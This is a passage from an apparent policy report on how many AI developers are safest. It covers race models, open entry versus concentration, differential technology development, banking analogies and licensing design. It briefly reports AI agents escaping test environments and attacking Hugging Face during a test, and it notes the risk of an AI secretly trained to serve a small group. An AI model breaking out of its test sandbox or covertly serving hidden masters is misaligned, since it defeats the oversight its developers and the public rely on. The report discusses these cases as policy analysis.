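In the lower two rows, raising µ from 1 to 5 reduces the risk more than removing three of the five teams. The paper suggests directing research towards approaches in which a developer gains little by taking risks. That is a reason to want some alternative paradigms, but every team in the model has the same µ, so the model can't show what happens when one careful team with a different kind of AI competes against careless rivals. The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. In practice, a developer can cause harm without having won, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a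 test.

### What later models change

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result with a different model, in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each spends a larger share on speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected payoff from achieving AGI is negative, because a firm that dropped out would still suffer from a disaster.

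Below that number of developers, giving each one more resources makes a disaster less likely, because some of the resources go to safety. Above it, the extra resources make a disaster more likely. So a government that reduced the number of developers might also have to support the ones that remained.

An extra developer can also make the race safer. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that a public project designed to put safety before speed could encourage private companies to be more cautious. A limit on the number of developers that excluded this project would remove that benefit.

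Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, attaches numbers to the race. In this model, moving more slowly leaves more time for safety research, so a month's delay usually reduces the total danger. But a laboratory will accept the delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks, by at least

*N* × *r* + κ × (*N* − 1) × π

*N* is the number of laboratories, and *r* is the monthly discount rate, or how much they prefer to be paid sooner. κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning the market, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first part grows with *N* because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger. The second part grows with *N* because there are more rivals to take the prize from. With Gan's figures, the minimum is 5.0 percent a month for two laboratories, 8.3 percent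 for three and 10.6 percent for four. If one rule set the pace for all of them, the minimum would be 0.25 percent a month.

| Laboratories | Computing power spent on capability research | Months from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that surpasses top scientists | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 15 | 81% |
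| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Gan takes the 75 percent assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents the results as an illustration. If the chance of catastrophe with three racing laboratories is 25 percent instead, the common rule still reduces it to about 4 percent.

In this model, removing one of the three laboratories lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 percent. Keeping all three and making them move at the same slow pace lowers it to 6 percent. Nobody knows how to enforce a pace that slow, but even a common rule that delayed AI by no more than a year would lower the chance to 47 percent. A modest limit on speed would therefore reduce the modeled risk slightly more than removing a competitor, without shutting anyone out.

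Supporters of concentration can reply that only a small group would ever agree to such a limit. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) offers some support. It models two firms that can pause at any time, with no government forcing them to. When the firms are equally advanced, both pause as long as their AI is only slightly ahead of what safety research and institutions can handle. Once it is too far ahead, they race, and in the model each further step then adds no more danger than the one before. Because the model has only two firms, it can't show whether five could also agree to pause.

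The models differ on how much one company can achieve alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down when one firm convincingly commits to doing so. In Gan's version, if one of three laboratories slows to the common pace, the other two cut the share of computing power they devote to research only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe then falls to 57 percent, a reduction about a quarter as large as the common rule would achieve.

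Gan also finds that laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their findings immediately, because nobody could get ahead. That would work for any number of developers. But real companies would publish late or keep some results private, and foreign rivals would read whatever they did publish.

### Adding up the chances of disaster

A simpler argument for fewer developers doesn't assume that they are racing each other. Suppose each developer has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, independently of the others. The chance that *n* developers all avoid one is 0.98^*n*, so the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98^*n*. That is 9.6 percent for five developers and 33 percent for twenty. The OECD found that the number of developers offering the best combinations of quality and price rose from two to eight in three years. By this calculation, the risk would have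 risen from 4 to 15 percent.

The calculation fails if developers make the same mistakes. If they all train language models in much the same way, a flaw in that method affects all of them. Suppose 1.5 percentage points of each developer's 2 percent risk of disaster come from such a flaw, and that this shared risk is the same however many developers there are. The other 0.5 points come from the developer's own errors.

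| Developers | All risk independent | Three-quarters shared | All risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 4% | 2% |
| 20 | 33% | 11% | 2% |

Reducing the number of developers from twenty to five lowers the risk by 24 percentage points if the developers' risks are independent, and by 7 points if most of the risk is shared. If all of the risk is shared, having fewer developers does not lower it.

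Recent incidents suggest that AI developers share much of the risk. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Meta disclosed a test in which its models reached beyond the test environment, much as Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents did. The three companies may have had similar accidents because their models learned similar behaviors, or because their engineers built tests in similar ways. Either explanation would weaken a calculation that assumes the companies' risks are independent, although each company could fix poorly isolated test machines on its own more easily than it could fix learned behaviors.

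The number of companies may also be the wrong measure of how many chances there are for disaster. If one company absorbed four others and kept training as many risky models as all five had, there would be as many chances as before.

A different paradigm would not have the same flaw, but it would reduce the danger only if people used it to replace the flawed systems or guard against them. If LawZero sold Scientist AI while five other companies kept selling language models, the flaw those models share would remain, and LawZero would add a small risk of its own. If the five companies used Scientist AI to monitor their models, adding LawZero as a developer could make all five safer.

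### One Western project or several

The analysis of a single Western AGI project by Forethought, which updated it in March 2025, covers racing, security and the concentration of power.

A merger would end competition between Western companies, but Forethought expects this to improve safety less than it seems. Teams inside one project can still race each other, and regulation could restrain separate projects without a merger. Competitors also have reasons to scrutinize each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

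The effect on competition with China is even less clear. Pooling American computers could lengthen America's lead, which would let the country slow down when AI became most dangerous. But China might pool its own computers in response, and bureaucracy could slow the merged project. If politicians had justified the merger as necessary to beat China, they would also find it hard to order a pause.

A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more help from the government. It would also be a more valuable target, so it might face more serious attacks, and sooner. Forethought thinks a merger would do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the means and a strong motive. The government could also require good security at several companies.

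Forethought objects mainly to the power that a single project would have. No competitor would have the expertise to expose its misconduct, and it would have little reason to sell its best systems to anyone. It would also work closely with the president. Someone inside could train the AI to secretly serve a small group, and fewer outsiders would be able to notice. The project could have a constitution with many checks and balances, but Forethought doubts that these would constrain the project once it was powerful enough to ignore them. Forethought therefore leans against centralizing, although it thinks the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

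One reply is that this verdict assumes misaligned AI is fairly unlikely to cause doom. Forethought put the chance below 10 percent. Human abuse of power is the bigger problem only if people remain in charge, so someone who puts the chance of losing control at 50 percent could accept the same reasoning about power and still prefer one project.

Critics also replied that several projects are only as secure as the weakest one, since a thief needs just one copy of a model. And if a single project would be slower, it would leave more time to prepare for dangerous abilities. But a government might put careless people in charge of a single project, which would make it more dangerous in every respect.

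Most of the policies that governments are considering would leave several developers. With four licensed companies, the objection about power is weaker, but so is the claim about racing, because four companies can still race each other. Forethought mentions that a merger might reduce innovation, but only as something that could slow America down. It does not consider that the lost ideas might have included a safer kind of AI.

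### Whether a few banks are easier to supervise

Economists have tested a similar claim about banks. Some argued that countries with a few large banks should have fewer crises, because a few large banks are easier to supervise than hundreds of small ones. *Bank Concentration, Competition, and Crises* (Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine, 2006) examined this using data on 69 countries from 1980 to 1997, a period with 47 systemic banking crises. It measured concentration by the three largest banks' share of banking assets and estimated how concentration affected the chance of a crisis, controlling for economic conditions, bank regulation and national institutions.

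Banking crises were less likely in countries with more concentrated banking, but more likely where regulations and institutions restricted competition. Taken together, these findings suggest that crises would be least likely in a country that has a few large banks but lets new ones enter easily. By analogy, a regulator should worry less about the number of AI developers than about whether a rule keeps new ones out.

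In a follow-up study, *Bank Concentration and Fragility* (2007), the same three economists looked for the reason. They found some signs that banks in concentrated systems were larger and better diversified, but little evidence that supervisors could monitor them more easily. Diversification protects a bank because a slump in one industry rarely ruins a lender to many industries. An AI company that builds all its products on one family of models would lack this protection.

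Other researchers disagree about concentration itself. Klaus Schaeck, Martin Čihák and Simon Wolfe studied 45 countries in *Are Competitive Banking Systems More Stable?* (2009), using a measure of how competitively banks set their prices. They found fewer crises in competitive systems and more in concentrated ones. Neither study was an experiment, and countries with few banks differ from others in ways that are hard to measure.

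The 2008 financial crisis provided examples both for and against having a few dominant firms. Canada, which had a handful of dominant banks, got through it without a bank failure. Iceland's three dominant banks all collapsed within a week in October 2008. They had followed similar strategies and grown to about ten times the size of the national economy, and a parliamentary commission later found that their supervisor had been too weak to control them. Having only three banks to inspect did not help much, because each was too large and complicated for the inspectors to handle. A regulator overseeing three AI laboratories, each running thousands of agents, could have the same difficulty.

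A large bank can also be *too big to fail*, meaning that its collapse would wreck the economy. Its managers and creditors then expect a government rescue and may take more risks. Britain had to rescue Royal Bank of Scotland in 2008, when the bank's balance sheet was larger than the country's annual output. Beck and colleagues counted how often crises happened, but not how much each one cost. If concentration halved the number of crises but made each three times as expensive, the total cost would rise by half.

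The equivalent in AI would be a developer too important for the government to shut down. Suppose three companies supplied all the advanced AI in hospitals, banks and the army. An inspector who found a dangerous fault in one company's models could recommend switching them off, but that would remove about a third of the country's supply at once. With ten suppliers and some variety among them, a threat to withdraw one company's licence would be much more credible.

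### What six companies agreed to in September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence was a practical test of whether small numbers make agreement easier. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Companies that train frontier models are supposed to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
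2. An internal team makes sure these controls work.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses them from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the results.

The agreement came together in about a week. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). He discussed it with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and sent round a draft, and Huang gathered support among the other guests before a White House lunch, according to *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Thirty companies would probably not have managed this so quickly.

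Larger groups can also agree, though, when the terms are easy to accept. Fifteen companies had joined an earlier set of voluntary White House commitments by September 2023, and sixteen, including China's Zhipu, signed another set at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. A small group also did not guarantee that everyone joined. The heads of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon were at the lunch, but neither company signed.

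The terms were also easy to accept in September, because the accord set no penalties and originally had no deadlines. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed that it was only a start. Such promises have a short record. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found limited evidence that these are effective in the long term.

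The companies have since agreed on dates with a government task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

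These dates make it easier to notice a company that does nothing. But the commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The accord also doesn't require companies to publish the findings, so outsiders may learn that an audit took place but not whether the company passed.

The accord does not limit how fast the companies develop AI, and speed matters most in Gan's model. If audits led all three laboratories in that model to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of their computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent, but the laboratories would respond to the lower danger by racing faster. If they kept safety research at 25 percent and also followed a common rule on speed, the chance would be about 4 percent.

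The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. A small group can do this efficiently, and its members know a lot about how their models fail. But LawZero and AMI Labs are not in the group, so the standards will probably be written for large language models. A later law could make those standards compulsory for everyone.

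## Does favoring safer technology require open entry?

Whether LawZero's absence from the September accord matters depends partly on differential technology development, the principle that protective technologies should arrive before dangerous ones. A government that accepts this principle could let anyone compete, pay for the safer technology, or hold back all advanced AI. These policies would affect a new entrant very differently.

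### How the principle developed

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) proposed the principle because he doubted that bans on profitable technologies could prevent every violation. A ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer may work well enough despite some violations, but a single violation of a ban on tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild could be fatal. He thought people had more influence over the order in which technologies arrive, and could, for example, develop vaccines and sensors before biological weapons spread.

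In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), the researcher Michael Nielsen argues that Bostrom gave up on bans too easily. He compares bans to house locks, which are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. He also notes that Bostrom's list of technologies to speed up included superintelligence, because it could help build defenses against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now apply the principle that way.

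Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues developed the idea into advice for governments in *Differential technology development* in 2022. They divide the relevant technologies into those that increase risk and three kinds that reduce it. Their co-author Anders Sandberg defines the three kinds in a later book chapter with the same title. The AI examples below are this report's own.

| Category | What it does | Example | Possible AI example |
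|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Creates or worsens a danger | Making a virus more transmissible | An agent too capable for people to monitor |
| Safety | Modifies the risky technology | Carbon capture at a power station | A verifier around a language model |
| Defensive | Reduces the danger without modifying its source | A vaccine | Software that withstands attacks by AI agents |
| Substitute | Provides the same benefits with less risk | Solar power instead of coal | Scientist AI used instead of a language model |

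A safer AI paradigm would be what the original abstract of *Differential technology development* calls a low-risk substitute. It has to provide the benefits as well as the safety, so a harmless but useless system doesn't qualify. Entry matters most for this category, because substitutes compete with what incumbents already sell.

Sandberg's chapter discusses another of Bostrom's ideas, that people will eventually obtain every important capability unless research more or less stops. If so, a policy that shuts out a safer kind of AI only delays it, but the delay could do as much harm as a permanent exclusion if the dangerous kind arrives first.

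### The case for open entry

If nobody can tell in advance which design will be safer, a government has reason to let many people try. Suppose ten funders each have a 20 percent chance of recognizing a good but unusual design. If one of them decides for everyone, the design has a 20 percent chance of being funded. If any of the ten can fund it, the chance is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 percent. Sandberg argues the same point without the numbers, noting that a good project needs only one supporter.

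Having more funders also makes it more likely that somebody backs a dangerous design. If each funder has a 5 percent chance of doing so by mistake, the chance that at least one does rises from 5 percent with one funder to 40 percent with ten. Sandberg and others call this the *unilateralist's curse*. If there is one safer design and one dangerous one, then with these invented figures ten funders are better than one only if the dangerous design's harm would be less than about twice the safer design's benefit. The calculation also assumes that the funders judge independently, but ten investors who read the same papers and ask the same experts may form only two or three independent opinions.

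Sandberg also warns that incumbents often ask for bans on their competitors in the name of the public interest. Canada prohibited margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied against it.

Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain platform Ethereum, has built a broader philosophy on this principle called *d/acc*, for defensive acceleration, though the "d" also stands for decentralization, democracy and differential. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he recommends speeding up technologies such as air filtering, vaccines and secure software, which protect people without giving anyone more power over them. He distrusts plans that give a small group extreme power and hope that it will act wisely. His followers seem to agree. In his online polls, they overwhelmingly preferred delaying a dangerous technology by ten years to letting it be monopolized, whichever of three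 monopolists he suggested.

Buterin adds in *d/acc* (2025) that the people at the center may cause the danger themselves. His example is Covid, which he thinks may have come from government-funded research. A single licensed AI project could make a similar mistake, and nobody outside it would be able to build an alternative.

But Buterin thinks people have to choose deliberately which technologies to speed up, because pursuing profit will not lead them to the right ones. He would make users liable for the harm AI does, and probably also the companies that deploy and develop it. If that weren't enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. One method would be to make industrial AI chips stop working unless three international bodies approved them every week. Each approval would cover all the chips or none, so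 neither an incumbent nor a laboratory with a safer design could get its own exemption.

### The case for targeted support

Open entry lets someone build a safer system, but it doesn't make anyone pay for it. Nielsen argues that markets are good at safety when the danger falls quickly and visibly on the customer. After three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jets, crashed within a year, rival manufacturers soon learned to build safer aircraft. Markets do much worse when the harm is slow, hard to measure or falls on someone other than the customer, such as the stranger who lost a place in the gym class.

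Solar power is an example of support that worked. At first it could not compete on cost. According to Sandberg, the price of panels has fallen by about 20 percent each time total shipments doubled, so a hundredfold increase in shipments cuts the price by about 77 percent. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin attributes solar power's improvement to decades of concern about the climate, which motivated engineers to work on the technology and companies and governments to fund them.

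Governments could support solar power without knowing which manufacturer would win, because they knew that generating electricity from sunlight emits no carbon dioxide. To support a safer kind of AI in the same way, they would need to know which kind is safer.

### A model of clean and dirty technology

In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), the economists Acemoglu, Aghion, Bursztyn and Hemous worked out when this kind of support succeeds. In their model, an economy uses a clean input and a dirty one that damages the environment. Researchers choose to improve whichever technology pays better.

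When the dirty technology has an early lead, researchers gain more from improving it because each improvement builds on a more advanced product and sells to a larger market. But the lead also makes the clean product scarcer and therefore more expensive, which increases the reward for improving it. If customers can easily switch between the two products, scarcity has little effect on the price, so researchers prefer the technology that is already ahead, and their work increases its lead.

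When researchers are equally likely to succeed with either technology and each improvement is small, the comparison comes down to

profit from clean research / profit from dirty research = (A_c / A_d)^((1 − α)(ε − 1))

A_c and A_d are the productivities of the clean and dirty technologies, and α measures how important machines are in production. ε measures how easily customers switch between the clean and dirty products. If ε is 3, a 1 percent rise in the relative price of one product cuts its relative use by about 3 percent.

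In AI, suppose language models are the dirty technology and an alternative is half as productive. With α at 1/3 and ε at 3, the exponent is 4/3, so research on the alternative earns 0.5^(4/3), or about 40 percent, of what research on language models earns. A subsidy would have to multiply the alternative's returns by 2.5 to make researchers indifferent between the two. If the government waited a year and language models became 50 percent more productive, the subsidy would have to multiply those returns by 4.3.

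Once the alternative overtakes language models, the same formula favors it. Researchers would then work on it for profit, and the government could end the subsidy. If the alternative improved by 80 percent a year and language models by 50 percent, it would catch up in about four years. In Arthur's model, a government pays users to adopt the neglected technology, whereas here it pays researchers to improve the technology until users would choose it without being paid.

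Acemoglu and colleagues find that the best policy combines the subsidy with a tax on the dirty product. The subsidy improves the clean technology over time, while the tax reduces harm now. A tax alone could redirect research, but it would have to be much higher and would cost consumers more. If the two products are close enough substitutes, both measures can be temporary.

With α at 1/3, a temporary subsidy can prevent disaster only if ε is at least 1.5. Below 1.5, customers use the two products partly together, so a better clean product makes the economy grow and increases demand for the dirty one. Pollution then keeps rising even if nobody improves the dirty technology.

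### Where the model may not fit AI

Scientist AI could either replace language models or monitor them. If it replaces them, a temporary subsidy might be enough. If it monitors them, better monitors would make language models more attractive, and companies would use more of them. The monitor could still reduce the total danger by making each use safer, but it wouldn't cause researchers to abandon language models. A government that wanted a replacement could end up paying for a monitor permanently.

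The carbon tax is harder to copy for AI, because an inspector can measure the carbon in a ton of coal but nobody can measure the danger in a model as precisely. A tax on training computation would miss efficient models and might fall on Scientist AI as heavily as on an agent. Buterin's liability rules would charge developers for actual harm, so officials wouldn't have to decide in advance which paradigm is safer. Liability works for small harms, such as a cancelled gym booking, but not for a catastrophe that costs more than the developer owns.

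In the model, damage also builds up gradually as people use more of the dirty product, so a government can watch it grow and adjust the subsidy. A dangerous AI system might do little harm and then suddenly do a great deal, and four years of catching up could be too slow.

Another problem for supporters of targeted funding is that the model assumes researchers can start working on the clean technology as soon as it is profitable. If a licence took two years to obtain, the subsidy would attract few newcomers during that time, while language models moved further ahead. Researchers could work for incumbents instead, but somebody must still be free to build the favored technology. The model supports the claim that an open market is not enough, but it doesn't show that a subsidy can replace open entry.

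### The case for restraint

Some people accept that markets neglect safety but doubt that competition or subsidies would help in time, because a new AI paradigm might become powerful before anyone knew how to control it. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests that applying the principle of favoring safer technology might involve delaying advanced AI while funding safety research. MIRI's draft treaty would go further and ban some research into new methods.

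The 2022 paper recommends waiting only while the delay reduces total risk. Each extra year of safety research will probably produce less than the last, and other technologies, such as self-replicating nanotechnology, could become dangerous in the meantime. If another year of research cut the risk from AI by 1 percentage point and the wait added 0.2 points of risk from other sources, the delay would be worthwhile. Once a year of research cut the risk by less than 0.2 points, it would be better to go ahead.

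Restraint is also easier when few developers are building a technology. According to a passage quoted in the forum post *Thinking Out Loud*, Sandbrink and his co-authors acknowledge that delaying a technology may be difficult unless a single developer, or a handful that coordinate, leads it. The other half of the principle, finding a substitute, is easier when many people are looking.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models competition between states, gives another reason to worry about newcomers. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A cheaper paradigm could help it catch up. If companies behave the same way, open entry could let a company that was cautious while behind catch up and start selling an untested product.

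But regulators can restrain a technology without keeping entrants out. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a regulator that limits how widely people can use a technology and adjusts the limit as it learns about the harms. Slower growth also leaves time to develop laws and technical protections, and the model allows for harms that become harder to fix as the technology spreads. If each technology had its own limit, a laboratory with a few hundred users could keep experimenting, while a company with a billion users would have to wait for evidence before expanding. The limits would therefore affect incumbents first. They would work less well for a very capable system, which could be dangerous with only one user.

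### Objections to the principle itself

All of this assumes people can tell safer technology from riskier technology, and they have often been wrong. In the 1960s, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that don't reflect radar. Military censors saw no value in the work and let him publish it, and American engineers later used it in developing the stealth bomber. Even a purely protective technology can have a bad effect. Nielsen's example is a missile shield, which might make a country more willing to attack because it no longer fears retaliation.

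Sandberg replies that prediction is easier when the danger comes from a defining feature of the technology, improvements are small, and use spreads slowly. Physicists could predict that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than ordinary bombs because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. An AI equivalent might be training that rewards a system for getting results. An inspector could look for such training without knowing what the finished system would do. However, AI has more uses than most technologies, and Sandberg also thinks the principle works less well for technologies with many uses.

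Nielsen recommends repeated assessments by a variety of independent people. That supports having many evaluators, but they don't all have to build AI. A country with three developers and thirty competent critics might judge new designs better than one with thirty developers that all use the same tests. The critics would still need a prototype to examine, so at least one developer would have to be allowed to build one.

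Another objection is that safety research can make AI more capable. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI do what people intend. In this method, people rate a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer. OpenAI's paper *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022) reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI then used the method to make ChatGPT.

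The mathematician John von Neumann raised a more general version of this worry in 1955, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) recounts. He argued that the parts of technology are so intertwined that stopping the harmful ones would require ending all progress. He thought attempts to keep military science separate from open science succeeded for perhaps five years.

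Half a decade could be long enough, because the principle is about which technology arrives first. Suppose a dangerous capability would otherwise arrive in six years and adequate safeguards in eight. A project that brings the safeguards forward by three years and the capability by one would close the gap, with both arriving in year five. Safety research can therefore be worth doing even when it speeds up capabilities, provided it speeds up safety more. But researchers have to estimate both effects before they start, and they have an interest in believing that their own work meets this condition.

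### What the principle implies about entry

Differential technology development doesn't always require open entry. The need for open entry depends mainly on whether anyone can recognize a safer design in advance and whether a small experiment could cause irreversible harm.

| | Small experiments are safe | Even a small experiment could be catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can recognize a safer design in advance | Let anyone experiment, and require evidence before a system grows | Hold back all developers, including those with alternatives, until researchers can judge the designs |
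| Officials can recognize a safer design, but customers won't pay for it | Fund the design, and let any competent team work on it | Fund a few closely supervised teams, and keep others out |

If officials could recognize the safer design and customers would pay for it, the government would not need to subsidize small experiments, only to avoid obstructing them.

Most of the alternatives probably belong in the left-hand column while they are small, because a prototype of Scientist AI or a world model can't do much damage. The brain-like learner that Byrnes describes might belong in the right-hand column, since it could become powerful with little computation. As any system becomes more capable, it moves towards the right-hand column and the case for letting anyone build it weakens.

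None of these cases justifies a rule that stops entrants while incumbents keep making the current kind of AI more powerful, unless there is evidence that the entrants' designs are more dangerous. A design's unfamiliarity is a reason to test it before scaling it up, but the next generation of language models is also untested, so a government that relies on the principle to hold back new designs should be prepared to hold back those models too.

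## Weighing a policy and writing rules that leave room for other approaches

A legislator voting on a bill needs to compare the danger it would remove with the safer AI it might shut out. For example, a hypothetical licensing law could require every developer of an advanced model to get approval before release. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose today's kind of AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and an alternative would have a 4 percent chance. Without the law, the alternative has a 20 percent chance of maturing. If it matures, there is a 50 percent chance that people adopt it in place of today's AI. The law would cut the chance of maturing by 40 percent, from 20 to 12 percent. The cost of lock-out is then

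cut in the chance of maturing × that chance × chance of adoption × risk removed

= 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 6 = 0.24 percentage points

Suppose also that better oversight lowers the risk by 1 percentage point, whichever kind of AI people use. The total risk is then 9.4 percent without the law and 8.64 percent with it. The law lowers the country's risk by 0.76 points, even though it greatly harms the alternative.

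### What would reverse the result

With these figures, even a law that made the alternative impossible would subtract only 0.6 points, which is less than the oversight adds. Critics could most easily reverse this result by showing that the oversight achieves little.

| Change to the example | Gain from oversight | Cost of lock-out | Effect of the law on total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.24 | 0.76 points lower |
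| The law makes the alternative impossible | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 points lower |
| Oversight is mostly paperwork | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.14 points higher |
| The alternative has a 50 percent chance of maturing, and the law cuts it by 80 percent | 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 points higher |
| Today's AI carries a 30 percent risk | 1 | 1.04 | 0.04 points higher |

The last row supports critics less than it seems to, because if today's AI were three times as dangerous, oversight would probably remove more danger too. If oversight removed a tenth of the risk, as in the original example, the gain would be 3 points and the law would easily be worth passing. So believing that AI is very dangerous doesn't by itself favor either side.

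Legislators can also use the formula to compare two versions of a law. Suppose an exemption for small experiments would reduce the cut from 40 to 10 percent but lose 0.05 points of oversight. The loss from lock-out would fall from 0.24 to 0.06 points, a gain of 0.18. The law was already worth passing without the exemption, but adding it would improve the law by a net 0.13 points.

### Testing an alternative before adopting it

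The example assumes that everyone knows the alternative is safer. Suppose instead that the alternative is equally likely to carry a 4 percent or a 16 percent risk. The average is 10 percent, the same as for today's AI, so adopting the alternative without finding out which risk it carries would not lower the expected risk.

If a regulator can tell whether the alternative is safer than today's AI and allows it only when it is, people adopt it half of the time, which reduces the risk by 6 points. The other half of the time they keep today's AI, so the average reduction is 3 points. A test that is right 80 percent of the time would still reduce the risk by 1.8 points on average, but a test no better than a coin toss would not reduce it at all. A regulator that knew only how to test chatbots might do little better than a coin toss with Scientist AI.

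In the imagined country, the alternative matures and wins customers 10 percent of the time without the law and 6 percent of the time with it. A perfect test would therefore be worth 0.3 points if the law discouraged nobody, and 0.18 points if it discouraged as many developers as before. This gain requires both the test and entrants whose AI can be tested, so open entry and oversight can support each other. If nobody would have run the test without the law, the law gains 0.18 points from the alternative instead of losing 0.24.

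Developers might run good tests without a law, though, in which case the law would deserve less credit. Testing can also be dangerous, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. If each test carried a half-point risk of catastrophe, the average gain from a perfect test would fall from 3 points to 2.5.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula counts only catastrophes, so it treats three powerful companies and thirty weaker ones as equally good if the risk is the same. Someone who shares Forethought's worry about concentrated power has to weigh the concentration of power separately.

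It also leaves out how hard a mistake is to undo. A legislature can repeal a licensing law, but that won't reassemble a research team that broke up three years earlier. A catastrophe is even harder to reverse. Both are reasons to prefer a rule that officials can tighten or loosen as they learn more.

Foreign developers affect both the harm from lock-out and the benefit of oversight. If half of the discouraged entrants moved abroad and carried on, the harm from lock-out would fall from 0.24 to 0.12 points. But if half of the danger came from countries without the law, the benefit of oversight might be only 0.5 points. A country that drove an alternative abroad would also lose the chance to test it during development.

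The biggest problem is that nobody has measured any of these numbers. Suppose the cut could be between 10 and 80 percent, the chance of maturing between 5 and 50 percent, the chance of adoption between 20 and 80 percent, and the risk removed between 1 and 10 points. The risk reduction lost through lock-out could then be between 0.001 and 3.2 points. A minister who announced that a law would lose 0.24 points of risk reduction would be presenting a guess as a measurement. The formula is more useful for identifying which guesses people disagree about.

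Legislators can write rules that give them better evidence for judging AI policies. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes their dilemma: acting too early may entrench ineffective policies, and acting too late may leave people in danger. California's frontier-AI law addresses this by making companies disclose their safety practices and the evidence for them, and by giving public bodies ways to check. But the law won't produce much evidence about other kinds of AI unless some of their developers also report.

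### Choosing who has duties

Compute thresholds suited the regulation of large language models because pretraining at scale takes a lot of chips and energy, which officials can track, and because the size of a run roughly predicts what the model will be able to do. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that these advantages are specific to one way of building AI.

A law could instead impose duties once a model can do something dangerous, such as help someone make a weapon. Such a law would cover an efficient language model and a brain-like learner equally, and exempt a huge model that only forecasts the weather. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have CAISI develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and keep it current.

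The drawback is that a developer has a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding them would bring new duties, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They add that abilities are hardest to judge during training, when some of the dangers may first appear.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would assign legal duties by company. In their sample wording, a law applies to any developer that spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion a year on research towards general AI. They compare AI to banking, where a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

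Duties that apply to a company rather than to each model can address risks that don't come from any single model, such as a spy on the staff or hundreds of small models working together. Legislators also don't need to define when a modified model counts as a new one. A company could instead report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found in its models.

This would suit most entrants. AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion, would reach the threshold only if it spent nearly all of that in one year. An incumbent would have the same duties for an unusual project, such as Genie at Google DeepMind, as for its language models.

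The sample wording singles out "deep neural networks or comparable machine learning architectures" trained on large and varied data, so lawyers might argue over whether it covers a brain-like learner. An easy fix would be to define the research only by its aim.

A more serious weakness is that a small company could build something dangerous for much less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous systems behind the frontier. They worry less about large companies hiding their spending in subsidiaries, because courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one.

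The two approaches would work better together. Spending could determine which companies must run tests, so that none could avoid its duties by choosing not to test. The results could determine how strict the remaining duties are. The regulator would still need a power of designation, like the European Commission's, to cover cheap but dangerous systems. An official could use this power against any unfamiliar system, so the developer should get written reasons and a chance to appeal.

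### Evidence that suits more than one design

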